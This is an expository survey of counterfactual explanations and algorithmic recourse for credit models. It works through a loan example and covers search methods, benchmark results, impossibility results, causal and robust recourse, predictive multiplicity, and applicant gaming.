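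Much of the difference between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations lies in how distance is measured. Most adversarial methods make tiny changes to very many pixels, whereas a readable explanation should change a few inputs by meaningful amounts. But counterfactuals can share a problem with adversarial images, which seem to work because they lie slightly outside the space of real photographs, where the model's behaviour can be erratic. A search on a lender's network could likewise find that an income of 30.2 with a debt of 12.1 happens to bring approval. That counterfactual would be valid, minimal and true of the model, but it would tell the applicant about a quirk of the network. So an altered application also needs to resemble one that a real person might submit, and closeness to the original does not ensure this.

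### Diverse, exact and realistic counterfactuals

Later methods differ mainly in what they add to the basic search and in how much access to the model they need.

Mothilal and colleagues built DiCE to return several counterfactuals that differ from one another. Its rule averages the same two penalties over the set and subtracts a reward for diversity. For two counterfactuals, the reward is 1 − k², where k = 1/(1 + the distance between them). For larger sets, it is the determinant of a table of the k values for all pairs. Two identical counterfactuals have k = 1, so their reward is 0. With the original loan scales, incomes of 42 and 43 are 0.1 apart and have a reward of 0.17, while "income 42" and "debt 6" are 2.7 apart and have a reward of 0.93. *GradCFA* (2026), a method that combines counterfactuals with feature attributions, still uses this reward.

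Like the original search, DiCE needs gradients. It also tends to make larger changes to the original case when it produces more varied counterfactuals. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, found that when DiCE produced more diverse sets than their own method, its counterfactuals were often further from the original case.

Exact solvers can prove that they have found the nearest counterfactual, which neither gradient method can do. A programmer writes the model as equations or logical conditions, and general-purpose software for integer programming or logical satisfiability finds the nearest input that meets them, or proves that there is none. For the loan with a debt scale of 4, a solver that allows only whole missed payments would return the clean record and prove that no counterfactual is closer than 1.0. Such software also handles rules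 about which inputs may change. For a decision tree, a program can instead list every path that ends in approval and work out what changes each would require.

Finding the nearest counterfactual requires complete knowledge of the model and can take a very long time. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that this problem is NP-hard even if every input is a yes-or-no question and the model is a known logical formula, so no known method is fast on all such problems. Even confirming that a given counterfactual is the nearest is hard in general, whereas checking that it is valid takes one run of the model.

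Other methods try to stay close to real cases. FACE links similar past cases into a network and looks for a path from the refused applicant to an approved one, through regions with many cases. For the loan, the path might end at the applicant's neighbour, who has a clean record but a debt of 14 thousand. The neighbour is a real case but, at a distance of 1.5, not the nearest approved one. Matching the neighbour would also mean borrowing 2 thousand more, which would be poor advice.

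Generative methods learn to compress cases into a few numbers and rebuild them. They then search the compressed versions for a counterfactual, which should look like the training data when rebuilt. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) presents one such method, C-CHVAE, which works with any classifier and needs no distance between the original inputs. This avoids choosing scales by hand, but the learned compression determines which cases count as close, and it is harder to inspect than a list of scales.

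*FCx*, a newer example by Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), adds penalties for the number of changes, for landing where real cases are sparse, and for breaking causal rules, such as the rule that people do not get younger. The paper describes the results as guaranteed to be feasible, but penalties discourage violations without ruling them out.

| Family | What the program needs | What it can promise |
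|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (Wachter and colleagues, DiCE) | Gradients of the model | A nearby counterfactual if the search succeeds, with no proof that it is the nearest; DiCE adds variety |
| Exact solvers | The whole model, as equations or logical conditions | The nearest counterfactual, or proof that none exists, if the solver finishes |
| FACE | The model's outputs and a set of past cases | A real case that received the favourable decision |
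| Generative models | Past cases to learn from, and for some methods gradients | A realistic case, to the extent that the learned compression is good |
| Random search in widening circles | The model's outputs only, but very many of them | A valid counterfactual if it finds one, with no proof that it is the nearest |

### What happened when researchers reran the methods

Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, put 27 methods through the same tests in June 2026. They used four datasets and took at most 50 unfavourable decisions for each test. Their main measures are:

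- **Validity:** the share of cases for which the method found an altered input that did get the favourable output.
- **Distance:** the average straight-line distance between the original and the counterfactual.
- **Number of changes:** how many inputs differ.
- **Plausibility:** the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest neighbours in the training data, where lower is better.

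They also recorded the running time. These are the results for five methods on a neural network with 20 inputs that predicts whether borrowers will default.

| Method | Validity | Distance | Inputs changed | Distance to real cases | Seconds for 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.165 | 7.9 | 0.213 | 37.7 |
| DiCE | 1.00 | 1.083 | 7.8 | 0.323 | 348.9 |
| FACE | 0.90 | 0.470 | 6.4 | 0.148 | 1.2 |
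| C-CHVAE | 1.00 | 2.110 | 11.9 | 0.903 | 0.8 |
| CFVAE (another generative method) | 1.00 | 1.998 | 11.9 | 0.037 | 0.7 |

The original search found the counterfactuals closest to the borrowers' actual data, but it failed for three in ten borrowers. Its average distance appears to cover only the successes, which probably makes the search look better than it is. On a linear model of the same data it never failed. It also changed nearly eight inputs on average, so measuring distance by adding up the scaled changes does not reliably produce one-sentence explanations like those in the diabetes experiment. Of all the methods, one of the two generative ones did best on plausibility and the other, C-CHVAE, did worst. A developer who chose C-CHVAE for its realism would have done better on this measure with the plain gradient search.

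The exact method was slow, and the more diverse counterfactuals were further from the original case. The exact method, which works through the paths of decision trees, succeeded for every borrower and changed fewer than three inputs on average, but it needed more than eleven hours for a model of 100 trees. DiCE took about seven seconds per borrower. On a separate set of German credit data, DiCE's counterfactuals for a neural network were on average 1.07 apart and 1.10 from the original case. The corresponding distances for Leofante and Potyka's method were 0.26 and 0.23, so its counterfactuals were much closer to the applicant and much more alike.

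Ahmed and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall. Their exact figures deserve some caution. CFVAE's validity on a neural network trained on COMPAS, a set of criminal records, was 0.38 in the main run, which they cite as a severe failure. It averaged 0.77 when they repeated the test with four random samples of cases. DiCE's average distance on the linear model for the same data rose from 0.35 in the main run to 1.25 in the repeats. They describe the variation as minor, which is true among the four repeats but not between the repeats and the main run.

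They also checked whether each method matched the claims in its original paper. By their own labels, they fully confirmed the experimental claims of only three of the 27 methods and partly confirmed most of the rest. "Partly confirmed" covers very different cases. For one method, they reproduced 57 of 132 published figures to within 15 per cent. For others, including DiCE and FACE, they had no original figures to compare and checked only that the method behaved as described.

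They did not rerun the 2017 law-school and diabetes experiments either. On a small artificial problem, Wachter and colleagues' search crossed the boundary, and median-based scaling cut the change in a heavily penalized input from 0.238 to 0.003, which supports the point about scales.

### Properties that no method can combine

Better software would not remove every trade-off. Amgoud and Cooper define nine properties that people might want from a program that produces counterfactuals, and prove that seven combinations are impossible. All seven include the property they call success, that the program always returns an explanation. Two are contradictory almost by definition. For instance, an explanation cannot consist only of values the applicant already has and also change the decision when someone inserts those values into the application. The other five are more informative. A program that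 always returns an explanation, and never an empty one, cannot also do any of the following:

- name only values shared by everyone who received the same decision;
- give everyone with the same decision the same explanation, built only from values each person has;
- give everyone with the same decision the same explanation, built only from values each person lacks;
- name only values the person has, and promise that changing them in any way at all would change the decision;
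- name only values the person lacks, and promise that anybody with those values would get a different decision.

In the loan example, no explanation meets the fourth restriction. "If you did not have exactly one missed payment, the decision would have been different" is false, because two missed payments would also lead to a refusal. Income and debt can also change for the worse, so they do not qualify either. If the lender recorded only whether someone had ever missed a payment, the missed payment would qualify, because the only alternative would be a clean record. Amgoud and Cooper think such explanations suit people best where they exist, because they are short and need not list every possible new value. They base this on earlier psychological research and did not test it on users.

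Nearly all existing methods, including those of Wachter et al. and Mothilal et al., produce the least demanding of the five types of explanation that Amgoud and Cooper distinguish. This type gives new values that would change the decision for this person if everything else in the application stayed the same. At least one such explanation always exists if the person may change anything, but it may no longer hold if another value changes. For example, an income of 42 is enough for an applicant with a debt of 12 and one missed payment, but if the debt has meanwhile risen to 13, the score is −0.1 and the lender refuses again.

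## Turning a counterfactual into advice a person can follow

With a scale of 4 for debt, the refused applicant's nearest counterfactual is the clean payment record. Unless the missed payment is a clerical error, this is useless as advice, because the applicant can't go back and make the payment.

A counterfactual is *actionable* if it includes only changes the person can make. *Recourse* is a course of action that someone who was refused can take to get the favourable decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, argued that models used for lending or hiring should provide recourse. A readable model does not guarantee recourse, since an applicant could know every number in the loan formula and still have no way to get approved.

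### Permitted changes, costs and a choice of options

Someone has to mark each input as fixed, one-directional or free to keep out impossible advice. A person's place of birth is fixed. Age can only rise, and someone with a doctorate cannot lose it. Debt can rise or fall. In the loan formula, the number of missed payments can rise but not fall, so the search cannot lower it, and the nearest counterfactual becomes an income of 42.

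This makes the advice more useful to the applicant, but it explains the decision less well. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan warn that highlighting easy changes can hide how much a decision depended on something the person cannot change, such as race. People may then believe the outcome was in their control.

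The lender must also decide how hard each change is. The distances in the basic search come from the spread of the data, whereas Ustun and colleagues measure how far a change would move someone in the population's ranking. Suppose incomes of 30, 36 and 42 are at the 35th, 45th and 55th percentiles, and debts of 12, 9 and 6 are at the 70th, 55th and 40th.

| Option | Sum of scaled changes | Largest percentile shift |
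|---|---|---|
| Income 42 | 1.2 | 20 |
| Income 36 and debt 9 | 1.35 | 15 |
| Debt 6 | 1.5 | 30 |

All three options bring the score to exactly 0. The income rise ranks best if the shifts are added up, while spreading the effort over both inputs ranks best if only the largest shift counts. Ustun and colleagues use the largest shift to audit models. If its lowest possible value is 0.25, a person in that position must move at least one input by 25 percentiles or more to get approval.

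For advice to applicants, they propose a cost function that rises steeply near the top of the ranking. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves the share of people who earn more, while moving from the 50th to the 55th cuts it by a tenth. The first move therefore has a cost more than six times as high.

No such formula can determine whether this applicant would rather earn more or repay more, so Ustun and colleagues produce a list of options, which they call a flipset. The program finds the option that requires the smallest change, rules out that combination of inputs and searches again. If income may change in steps of 6 and debt in steps of 3, and the size of a change is the sum of the scaled changes, the applicant's list is an income of 42, then an income of 36 with a debt of 9, then a debt of 6. The search then stops because no other combination of inputs is left.

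### Recourse in linear models

Ustun and colleagues find each option with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For each input that may change, the program lists the permitted changes, such as +6 or +12 for income. Each change has a variable that is 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not. A plan can include at most one change per input, and its changes must together raise the score by at least the shortfall, which is 0.6 for the applicant. Standard software then finds the easiest plan or proves that no plan meets these conditions. In their experiments this took less than a tenth of a second.

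The method requires a linear model, in which a given change adds the same amount to anyone's score. For a neural network, Ustun and colleagues suggest using a linear approximation near the applicant, but the approximation could not prove that someone has no recourse.

They tried the method on records of 30,000 credit card customers, using logistic regression, a linear model, to predict who would default. Customers could change only their spending, their payments and their education. One refused customer could have qualified by paying $790 on the latest bill instead of nothing, or by paying $515 and having a zero balance in one more month.

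The researchers trained several versions of the model, varying the strength of a penalty for using more inputs. The penalty hardly affected the error rate. With a weak penalty everyone had recourse, but with a strong one some people had none, and the median difficulty of the changes the others needed to make rose from 0.20 to 0.39. Some people had no recourse because the model used an input recording whether someone had *ever* defaulted. The researchers suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults.

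In another experiment, they removed everyone under 35 from the training data, to imitate the shortage of young people in real credit records. Under the resulting model, the median young adult had to move some input by 66 percentiles to get approval, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages. Both models approved the same share of people overall.

One option the program gave a 28-year-old in this experiment included making one *more* payment 60 to 89 days late. This was possible because the researchers had let every input change except age and number of dependants. The program can give sensible advice only if the changes it is allowed to suggest are sensible.

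### People for whom no permitted change is enough

An applicant with three missed payments, an income of 30 and a debt of 12 has no recourse if the lender assumes that nobody can raise their income by more than 15. Even with an income of 45 and no debt, the applicant's score would be −0.1 + 2.25 − 2.4 = −0.25.

The conclusion depends on the limit of 15. Without it, an income of 50 and no debt would be enough. Ustun and colleagues show that a linear model gives everyone recourse if inputs have no limits and people can change at least one input that affects the model's output. They recommend loose limits for auditing, so that the results show drastic demands as very difficult changes instead of leaving them out.

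*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the most accurate model refuses people who can do nothing to change the decision. A lender knows only whether each of 150 people has applied before and whether they are at least 60 years old. Of the 42 who are at least 60 and have applied before, 27 did not repay and 15 did, so the most accurate model refuses all 42. None of them, including the 15 who repaid, can become younger or undo an earlier application.

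To detect such cases, Kothari and colleagues list every combination of inputs that a person could reach, then run the model on each. If the model rejects them all, the person has no recourse. This works for any model, and the lists can be reused with other models. The lists grow very quickly with the number of inputs, so the program splits the inputs into groups that can change independently and lists each group separately. If it still cannot finish a list and has found no approved combination, it marks the case as undecided. The method needs inputs with a limited number of values, so the researchers first divided continuous inputs into ranges.

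They imposed only rules that nobody would dispute. Some of these link inputs, such as the rule that two more years of account history make a person two years older. This is the share of refused people who had no recourse:

| Credit data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans (5,842 people) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit (1,000) | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
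| Give Me Some Credit (120,268) | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

XGBoost and random forests, which both combine many decision trees, were about equally accurate on the FICO data, so a lender could have left fewer people without advice they could follow by choosing XGBoost. The random forest did worst on two datasets but far better than the others on the third, so lenders would have to check each model. The true shares of people without such advice are probably higher, since real people also face individual limits.

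Other tools handled these cases badly. For XGBoost on the FICO data, DiCE gave 42.1 per cent of refused people advice that broke the rules. It found no advice for another 42.7 per cent, though about half of them had recourse. Ustun and colleagues' program gave impossible advice to 41.1 per cent of the people whom logistic regression refused, because it could enforce rules about single inputs but not rules linking them. When Kothari and colleagues applied only simple rules, about 99 per cent of refused people appeared to have recourse, so a lender that reports nearly universal recourse may have left rules out.

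People who are permanently refused loans also cannot show that the model was wrong about them. Lenders learn who repays only from the loans they make, so these people never build the repayment records that could correct the model.

Checking people one at a time covers only those in the data. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, instead search a linear model for ranges of inputs in which nobody has recourse. Under the limits above, one such region contains everyone with three or more missed payments and an income below 35, whatever their debt. Even after adding 15 to their income and repaying all their debt, they would score below 0.

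The program looks for the largest such region and a proof that nobody inside it can reach approval. The proof uses Farkas' lemma, by which some weighted sum of a set of linear inequalities reduces to a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1 if no values satisfy them all. The search needs the model and a description of the population but no personal records, so a developer can run it before anyone is refused. Lawless and colleagues cite a British model for allocating livers that ruled out transplants for young patients no matter how ill they were.

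### What else changes when the applicant acts

Someone who has recourse according to the model may follow the advice and still be refused. Suppose the applicant is told to reach an income of 42 and takes a second job that pays 12 thousand. The job is out of town, so the applicant borrows 4 thousand for a car. The new score is −0.1 + 2.1 − 1.6 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the lender refuses again. With the car loan, the applicant would have needed an income of 50.

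The counterfactual held only for a debt of 12, but the applicant needed to know what would happen if they took the job. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore proposed searching for the *intervention* that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest set of changed inputs. An intervention is an action, and the search takes its knock-on effects into account.

This requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each input to the inputs it affects, and an equation for each effect. In their example, a lender adds a person's salary to five times their bank balance and approves if the total is at least $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. If nothing else changes, they need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people save 30 per cent of their salary, so that the balance is 0.3 × salary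 plus a personal remainder. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the remainder from the person's current figures: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything the salary affects. The balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000.

A rise of $10,000 is therefore enough. The side effect helps the applicant here, while the car loan hurt them, and a search that changes each input separately misses both effects.

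The graph can also represent inputs that people cannot set directly but can influence, such as a credit score. Under the simpler scheme, the lender would have to mark the score as either fixed, which is too strict, or free, which would produce the advice "raise your credit score" without saying how.

Karimi and colleagues compared the two approaches on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual meant waiting six years. The intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. For 50 people refused credit, following the nearest counterfactual would take on average 39 per cent more effort with logistic regression and 65 per cent more with a decision tree. These figures depend on the researchers' own graph, fitted equations and measure of effort, and nobody followed the advice in practice.

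Their method also assumes that each action sets one input, and they left actions that change several at once for later work. The second job is one of these, because it changes both income and debt. A modeller could add the job to the graph with arrows to both, but would first have to think of the car. Wachter and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2017 that a counterfactual should combine a change of income with a change of career to describe a realistic situation.

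### When nobody is sure of the causal graph

Small errors in the graph can ruin the advice. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and an applicant whose income exceeds spending by only 0.5. If the applicant's spending stays the same, 0.5 more income is enough. If they spend half of any extra income, they need a full unit more. If they spend all of it, no rise in income will get them the loan.

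Data on past applicants may not show which causal graph is right. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant where the records fit two explanations equally well, that savings reduce debt or that debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each explanation fails under the other. An action that directly changes both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under either.

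Li and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort among those that work under every graph that fits the data. Sometimes no such action exists, so a second version only requires the action to work under a chosen share of the graphs, and likelier graphs can be given more weight. They tested both versions on simulated people described by 20 inputs, for whom they knew the true causes. Relaxing the requirement raised the number of people who received a recommendation from 341 to 436 out of 1,000, but the number whose recommendation worked fell from 251 to 184. The share of recommendations that failed rose from 26% to 58%.

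The relaxed search produced more recommendations but fewer successes, probably because it also replaced some dependable actions with easier ones that failed. A lender that counted only how many people received advice would see an improvement. The strict version still failed for one person in four, because the fitted equations can be wrong even when the graphs agree.

Plečko and colleagues take the graph as known and address a different uncertainty, which is that a person's unrecorded circumstances may change between two attempts. A student who fails an exam and then attends office hours has the same ability at the second attempt, but may be more stressed or have slept less. Their methods estimate how much stays the same, using records of the same people before and after they acted where such records exist. These records would be better evidence than any simulation, but a lender has them only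 if it follows up refused applicants.

### What the lender does not know about the applicant

Even with a correct graph, the advice may not suit a particular person. Barocas and colleagues first object that the advice names a change in an input without saying what action would produce it. People can raise their income by changing jobs, asking for a raise or working longer hours, and a model that also counts length of employment will treat these differently. A new job resets the length of employment, so someone who changes jobs to reach the stated income may still be refused. Someone who waits for a raise improves both inputs and may need less income than the advice says.

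The scales are a problem too. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor's with $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice. Neither figure measures how much money, time or effort the change would require from that person. Percentiles have the same weakness, because they show how common an income is, not how hard it is for this applicant to reach.

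The lender also doesn't know what else is going on in the applicant's life. Advice to stay in a job to build up length of employment is bad for someone who needs another employer's health insurance. Lenders could tailor their advice if they collected information about applicants' health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices.

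Choosing which advice to give also gives the lender power. Loans come with different interest rates, and a lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for the most profitable one without mentioning a cheaper loan that the applicant could also get. A longer list of options would make this harder to do, but it would also reveal more of the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

### Asking people, and comparing the burden between groups

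Asking people what they can do is a less intrusive way to find out. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose asking before the search starts. Applicants say which inputs they can change, and can also rank these by difficulty or give each a score. The program then excludes the inputs they can't change and penalizes changes to the harder ones more heavily.

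Applicants only have to answer questions about inputs the lender already uses, without giving reasons. Someone who cares for a parent and cannot work more hours could mark income as fixed, and the program would propose a debt of 6. This largely avoids the autonomy paradox, though it does not change the lender's choice among loans. Budde and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, since false answers would only get them worse advice.

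In their experiments, honest answers that ruled out inputs could make recommendations much less likely to succeed and less realistic. Difficulty scores did less harm, but the program still recommended changes to the inputs people least wanted to change. In the loan example, an applicant who can change neither income nor debt has no recourse. The general rules had hidden this existing problem until the applicant answered.

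These personal limits may also affect some groups more than others. Suppose men and women who are refused all need an income of 42, at a cost of 1.2. An audit that ignored these limits would find no difference between them. But if more of the women can't work longer hours, more of them are left with the debt option, at a cost of 1.5, or with no option. Budde and colleagues found that adding individual constraints could reveal such disparities between social groups. Ustun and colleagues had already found that the cost of recourse could differ between men and women with similar predicted risk, even though their model did not use gender.

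Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, try to make the advice itself fairer. They use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, to produce similar counterfactuals for similar people. They also reward the program when its recommendations succeed equally often in different groups and when each group has a similar number of options. They report that this worked on three standard datasets and that the counterfactuals stayed realistic and close to the original cases.

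Such a program is limited because it does not change the model. If the easiest route to approval is harder for one group than for another, advice cannot make it easier, and can equalise the effort only by sending the other group on a harder route than necessary. Better advice can help people who were not being shown their easiest route. For the rest, the lender has to change the model, for example by counting only recent defaults.

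## Whether the advice still holds when the applicant returns

An applicant who learns that an income of 42 would bring approval may need a year to earn it. The statement was true of the lender's model when the program ran the search, but it is only a forecast of a later decision, because the lender may have changed the model by the time the applicant reapplies. Even if the model stays the same, a minimal counterfactual takes the applicant only as far as the boundary, so an income of 41 scores −0.05 and the lender refuses. Bui and colleagues (2023), in *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore say that advice should withstand small slips in carrying it out as well as changes to the model.

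### A higher cut-off or a retrained model

Suppose the lender raises the cut-off from 0 to 0.2 after a bad year. The applicant returns with an income of 42, scores 0 and is refused again. An income of 46 would have been enough. The lender could have advised 46 from the start as a safety margin, but then the applicant would have had to earn 16 thousand more instead of 12. If the cut-off had stayed at 0, the last 4 thousand would have been unnecessary.

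Retraining can have the same effect even if the cut-off doesn't change. If the weight on income falls from 0.05 to 0.045 and the rest of the formula stays the same, the income required rises from 42 to 46.7.

In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal and colleagues (2020) found that updating models on new data could invalidate the advice of the leading methods, including causal ones. They also proved a trade-off between how much the advice requires an applicant to change and its chance of failing after an update. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) introduced ROAR, the first method designed for this problem, in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*. ROAR looks for a change that works under the worst model in a set of slightly altered ones. If the set contains every formula with an income weight between 0.045 and 0.055, the worst weight for this applicant is 0.045, so the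 advice is an income of 46.7.

Ahmed and colleagues tested seven methods meant to withstand such changes. They computed advice for a neural network trained on one set of German credit records, then checked it on a network trained on another. The share of advice that still worked ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across methods, and was 0.68 for ROAR. LARR, which scored 1.00, found no valid advice for anyone when the neural network was trained on the COMPAS criminal records, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence that a method will work in another.

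The extra effort can be large. On a linear model of the COMPAS data, both ROAR and the original search of Wachter and colleagues succeeded for everyone, but ROAR changed all seven inputs, at an average distance of 0.663, while the original search changed only one, at 0.162.

Some of that effort may be wasted. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) show that a set of models with parameters close to the current ones generally includes bad models, so advice that must also satisfy those models is stricter than it needs to be. They would consider only models about as accurate as the current one.

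Ganesh and colleagues also object that safer advice is less fair. The safest advice directs people towards profiles for which approved cases far outnumber refused ones, and those profiles mostly reflect how the majority lives. A self-employed applicant who could qualify by an unusual route would instead have to resemble the typical approved borrower. They conclude from a mathematical analysis and tests on 39 datasets that this most affects groups with few members in the data.

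### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models can make equally few errors overall and still disagree about particular people. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose the lender has a second model, as accurate as the first:

score = 1.1 + 0.03 × income − 0.15 × debt − 0.8 × missed payments

It also gives the applicant −0.6, but income counts for less and debt for more. The table shows how different pieces of advice would fare. Effort is the sum of the scaled changes, using the same debt scale of 4 as before.

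| Advice | Effort | Score under the first model | Approved if its cut-off rises to 0.2? | Score under the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 42 | 1.2 | 0 | No | −0.24 |
| Debt 6 | 1.5 | 0 | No | 0.3 |
| Income 36 and debt 9 | 1.35 | 0 | No | 0.03 |
| Income 46 | 1.6 | 0.2 | Yes | −0.12 |
| Income 42 and debt 10 | 1.7 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.06 |

An income of 46 meets the higher cut-off but fails under the second model, so a safety margin may not help when the weights change. Advice checked against both models would recommend an income of 36 with a debt of 9, which takes slightly more effort than changing only income, to 42.

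Now suppose the applicant can manage an effort of at most 1.2. Within that limit, an income of 42 satisfies the first model and a debt of 8 (effort 1.0) satisfies the second, but no single change satisfies both.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how often this happens. His program, ORPM, looks for the best change within a fixed budget for a weighted mix of models. It then gives more weight to the models that are furthest from approving the result, and repeats. On German credit data with a budget of 2, measured as a straight-line distance, these are the shares of refused people for whom success was possible:

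| Models | One model, on average | Every model, with a different change for each | Every model, with the same change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 linear models | 92.5% | 64.4% | 57.2% |
| 12 decision trees | 99.5% | 94.5% | 53.4% |

With the linear models, most of the loss occurs because at least one of the 24 would reject the person whatever they changed within the effort budget. With the trees, nearly everyone can satisfy each model separately, but the changes required often conflict. Raising the budget largely solves both problems. With a budget of 5, ORPM found a change that satisfied all 24 linear models for 99.7 per cent of people. With the trees, a budget of 3 raised the share of people who could satisfy every model with a single change to 90.9 per cent.

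These figures come from a harsher test than most applicants will face, since someone who reapplies is judged by one model, not 24. But the lender may adopt a model that the program never checked. Jabbari tried ORPM's advice on 50 further linear models. On the German data, the share of advice that every model approved fell from 57.0 per cent for the original 24 to 35.5 per cent for the new ones. On a larger dataset, Give Me Some Credit, it fell from 100 per cent to 0. A rival method that guards against a whole region of similar models still scored 99 per cent on that larger dataset.

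On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, with a set of decision trees and a small budget, people under 40 also succeeded less often than older people. The gap averaged 6.7 percentage points for a single tree and was 29.5 points when the same change had to satisfy every tree.

Ganesh and colleagues think the lender should share this burden. When it updates its model, it can choose from equally accurate candidates one that keeps earlier advice valid. If the lender has told most people to raise their income, it could keep the first formula, and if it has told them to reduce debt, it could switch to the second. Applicants don't have to make any extra effort and the lender loses little accuracy, though one model may not be able to keep everyone's advice valid.

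A lender could go further and promise to honour its advice for, say, twelve months. The applicant would need no safety margin against changes to the model. The lender would bear the cost instead, because after raising the cut-off to 0.2 it would still have to lend to some people who scored between 0 and 0.2. Such a promise is easier to defend when following the advice makes people more likely to repay, which is not true of all advice.

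### Gaming and real improvement

The applicant could reach a debt of 6 by paying back 6 thousand, or by having a relative take over 6 thousand of it on paper until the loan comes through. Both give a score of 0, but only the first makes the applicant better able to repay. Researchers call the second *gaming*. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores.

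If many people hide debt, the recorded figure predicts repayment less well, and a retrained model will give it less weight. Suppose retraining halves the weight on debt to 0.05 and moves the constant from −0.1 to −0.7. The original application still scores −0.6, but with a debt of 6 it now scores −0.7 + 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.3. The lender therefore refuses everyone in the applicant's position who followed the advice, including those who really paid down their debt.

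*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies when advice stops working because people follow it. In its main example, a company uses a model to choose whom to interview for software jobs. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A degree makes people better at the job, whereas GitHub activity is a result of already being good at it and can be faked with simple tools. Once enough applicants use those tools, a retrained model may ignore GitHub activity.

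Ordinary counterfactual search and causal recourse may both recommend the GitHub route, because both are designed to change the model's prediction. *Improvement-focused recourse* is a search for the easiest action that is likely to make the person actually qualified, which for a loan means likely to repay. If the model is accurate, the decision should then also change.

König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor influences several of the variables, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways. The first is when it recommends changing something that is merely a result of being qualified, such as GitHub activity. The second is when the model or the advice relies on such a result, even if the advice itself is sound.

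König and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a model that refuses only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity. These people all have little autonomy, a hidden quality that helps in the job. Among people who already have a degree, 55 per cent are qualified. Among refused people who go on to earn one, only about 18 per cent are, because they have less autonomy. The model cannot tell the two groups apart. If people who followed the advice make up a fifth of the new training data, the qualified share among degree holders falls to about 43 per cent. The model requires 50 per cent, so after retraining it refuses all degree holders, including those it used to accept. The only solution they see in such a case is a model that ignores GitHub activity, which may be less accurate.

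This second problem did not harm applicants in König and colleagues' experiments. They simulated people following the advice, retrained the model with a third of the data coming from those people, and compared acceptance rates. In a test based on real college admissions data, the rate fell by nearly 80 per cent for both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. It did not fall in any test for improvement-focused recourse. The drop was so large partly because they deliberately made changes that do not improve an applicant's qualifications easier than changes that do. The result shows how badly such advice can fail, but it is not an estimate of how often lenders' advice fails.

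Improvement-focused recourse usually takes applicants more effort than gaming would. Earning a degree, for example, takes far longer than installing a program that fakes activity. This kind of recourse also requires the lender to know what causes people to repay, which is harder than predicting whether they will.

Avasarala and colleagues change the model as well. Their program predicts how people will respond to a model, retrains the model on the predicted data, and repeats until the model stops changing. A lender that used the final model would have less reason to keep changing it. In simulations, the model stopped changing within a few rounds on Taiwanese credit card data. On partly artificial loan data, it never stopped changing when people responded strongly, although a slower version that adjusts the model in small steps made steady progress. Both versions assume that the lender knows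 the causal graph.

### A limited number of loans

Real improvement may not be enough if the lender can make only a fixed number of loans. Suppose ten people apply for four loans, and the four best scores are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the cut-off is 0. Three refused applicants then follow the advice and raise their scores to exactly 0. The lender still has only four loans, so four people are now tied for the last one. If the lender draws lots, each has a one-in-four chance. One of the four had a loan under the old ranking and may now lose it to one of the others.

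Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulated this on four real datasets and two artificial ones. When everyone who could reach the old cut-off did so, refused people as a group spent effort but gained hardly any more acceptances than if they had done nothing. As a remedy, Jabbari tested predicting how far the cut-off will rise and telling people to aim higher. Some versions also advise certain people not to try.

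Aiming higher takes much more effort. On income data from California, with 40 per cent of people accepted, Jabbari raised the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5 units. The share of refused people who later succeeded rose from 9.6 to 51.4 per cent, while average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same target led to about the same success with an average effort of 0.61, so tailoring the targets to each person nearly doubled the effort for no clear gain.

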